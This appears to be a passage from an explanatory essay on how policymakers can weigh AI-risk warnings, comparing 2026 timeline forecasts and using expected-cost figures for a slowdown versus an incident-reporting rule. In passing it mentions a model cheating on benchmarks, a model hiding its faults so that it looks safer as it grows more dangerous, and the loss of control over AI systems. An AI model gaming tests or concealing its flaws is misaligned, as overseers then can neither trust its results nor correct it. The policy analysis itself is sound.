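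Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson. A layperson may not understand how an astronomer calculated the date of the next eclipse, but can see on the day whether the prediction was right. AI alarms have a mixed record at best. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That failure counts against the engineer more than against Coxon, who has no comparable record of public predictions. Nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction, so officials have to judge forecasters on smaller questions, such as how quickly AI improves.

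### Two forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters differ widely even on those smaller questions. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours in the summer of 2026. If that pace of doubling continued, a model could complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, by around early 2029.

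The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found a much later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. These answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

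The forecasts differ partly because the two groups were measuring different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could complete a year-long software project in 2029 and still be a worse negotiator than the best lawyers, so both forecasts could be right. Neither forecast is an estimate of the chance of losing control. A model good enough at hacking might cause a catastrophe long before it met the institute's definition, so an official cannot use the 2050 date to dismiss Coxon's warning.

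The shorter-term parts of these forecasts are easier to check. The AI Futures Project's estimated doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months means that time horizons should grow about six- to eightfold in a year. If they only doubled, the estimate would look much too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An official could follow such results without understanding the models, but would need help to tell whether they reflect a real slowdown, a test that has become too easy, or a model that cheats, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

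### Acting before there is proof

Officials could reasonably wait for evidence they can check. Earlier warnings about AI and synthetic biology did not come true when predicted, and a legislature that restricted an industry after every sincere warning would do a lot of damage. Slowing AI development also has drawbacks, such as delayed medical research, and could let a rival country take the lead. Menin asked the witnesses how to balance safety against competition with China. A rule based on a forecast is also hard to defend in court and to repeal, because no event would clearly show that the forecast was wrong.

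Coxon answered that if companies wait for things to break, something like the Hugging Face attack will probably happen again with much more capable models. Officials can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct the cause. They can repeal an unnecessary rule, though perhaps not undo all the harm it did, but they may not be able to regain control of an AI system. Turner told the council that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, is "everyone's adversary" and may one day be more powerful than China. Waiting is also safe only if clear evidence arrives before serious harm, and a model that learns to hide its faults would look safer as it became more dangerous.

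The choice depends on the measure's cost as well as the probability of harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A slowdown would cost $100 billion and cut the risk by a tenth, while an incident-reporting rule would cost $50 million and cut the risk by a thousandth.

| Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Expected benefit of the slowdown (cost: $100 billion) | Expected benefit of the reporting rule (cost: $50 million) |
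|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |

On these invented figures, the slowdown is clearly worthwhile at 50%, breaks even at 10% and is not worthwhile at 1%. The reporting rule is worthwhile at all three. An official would have to settle much of the dispute between Coxon and Huang before supporting the slowdown, but not before supporting the rule.

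The calculation is less useful when the feared harm is extinction. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any expense, so an official could defend nearly any restriction by citing a risk that nobody can measure. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to demand better evidence for burdensome measures, but not to demand proof for measures that impose little burden.

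Several of the council's proposals, including those on incident reports and whistleblower protection, would probably cost little and could be useful even if Coxon is wrong. The cost of outside validation is harder to estimate. It might be very low for a large developer if the auditor worked while the company ran its own tests, but much higher if validation delayed every new model by several months.
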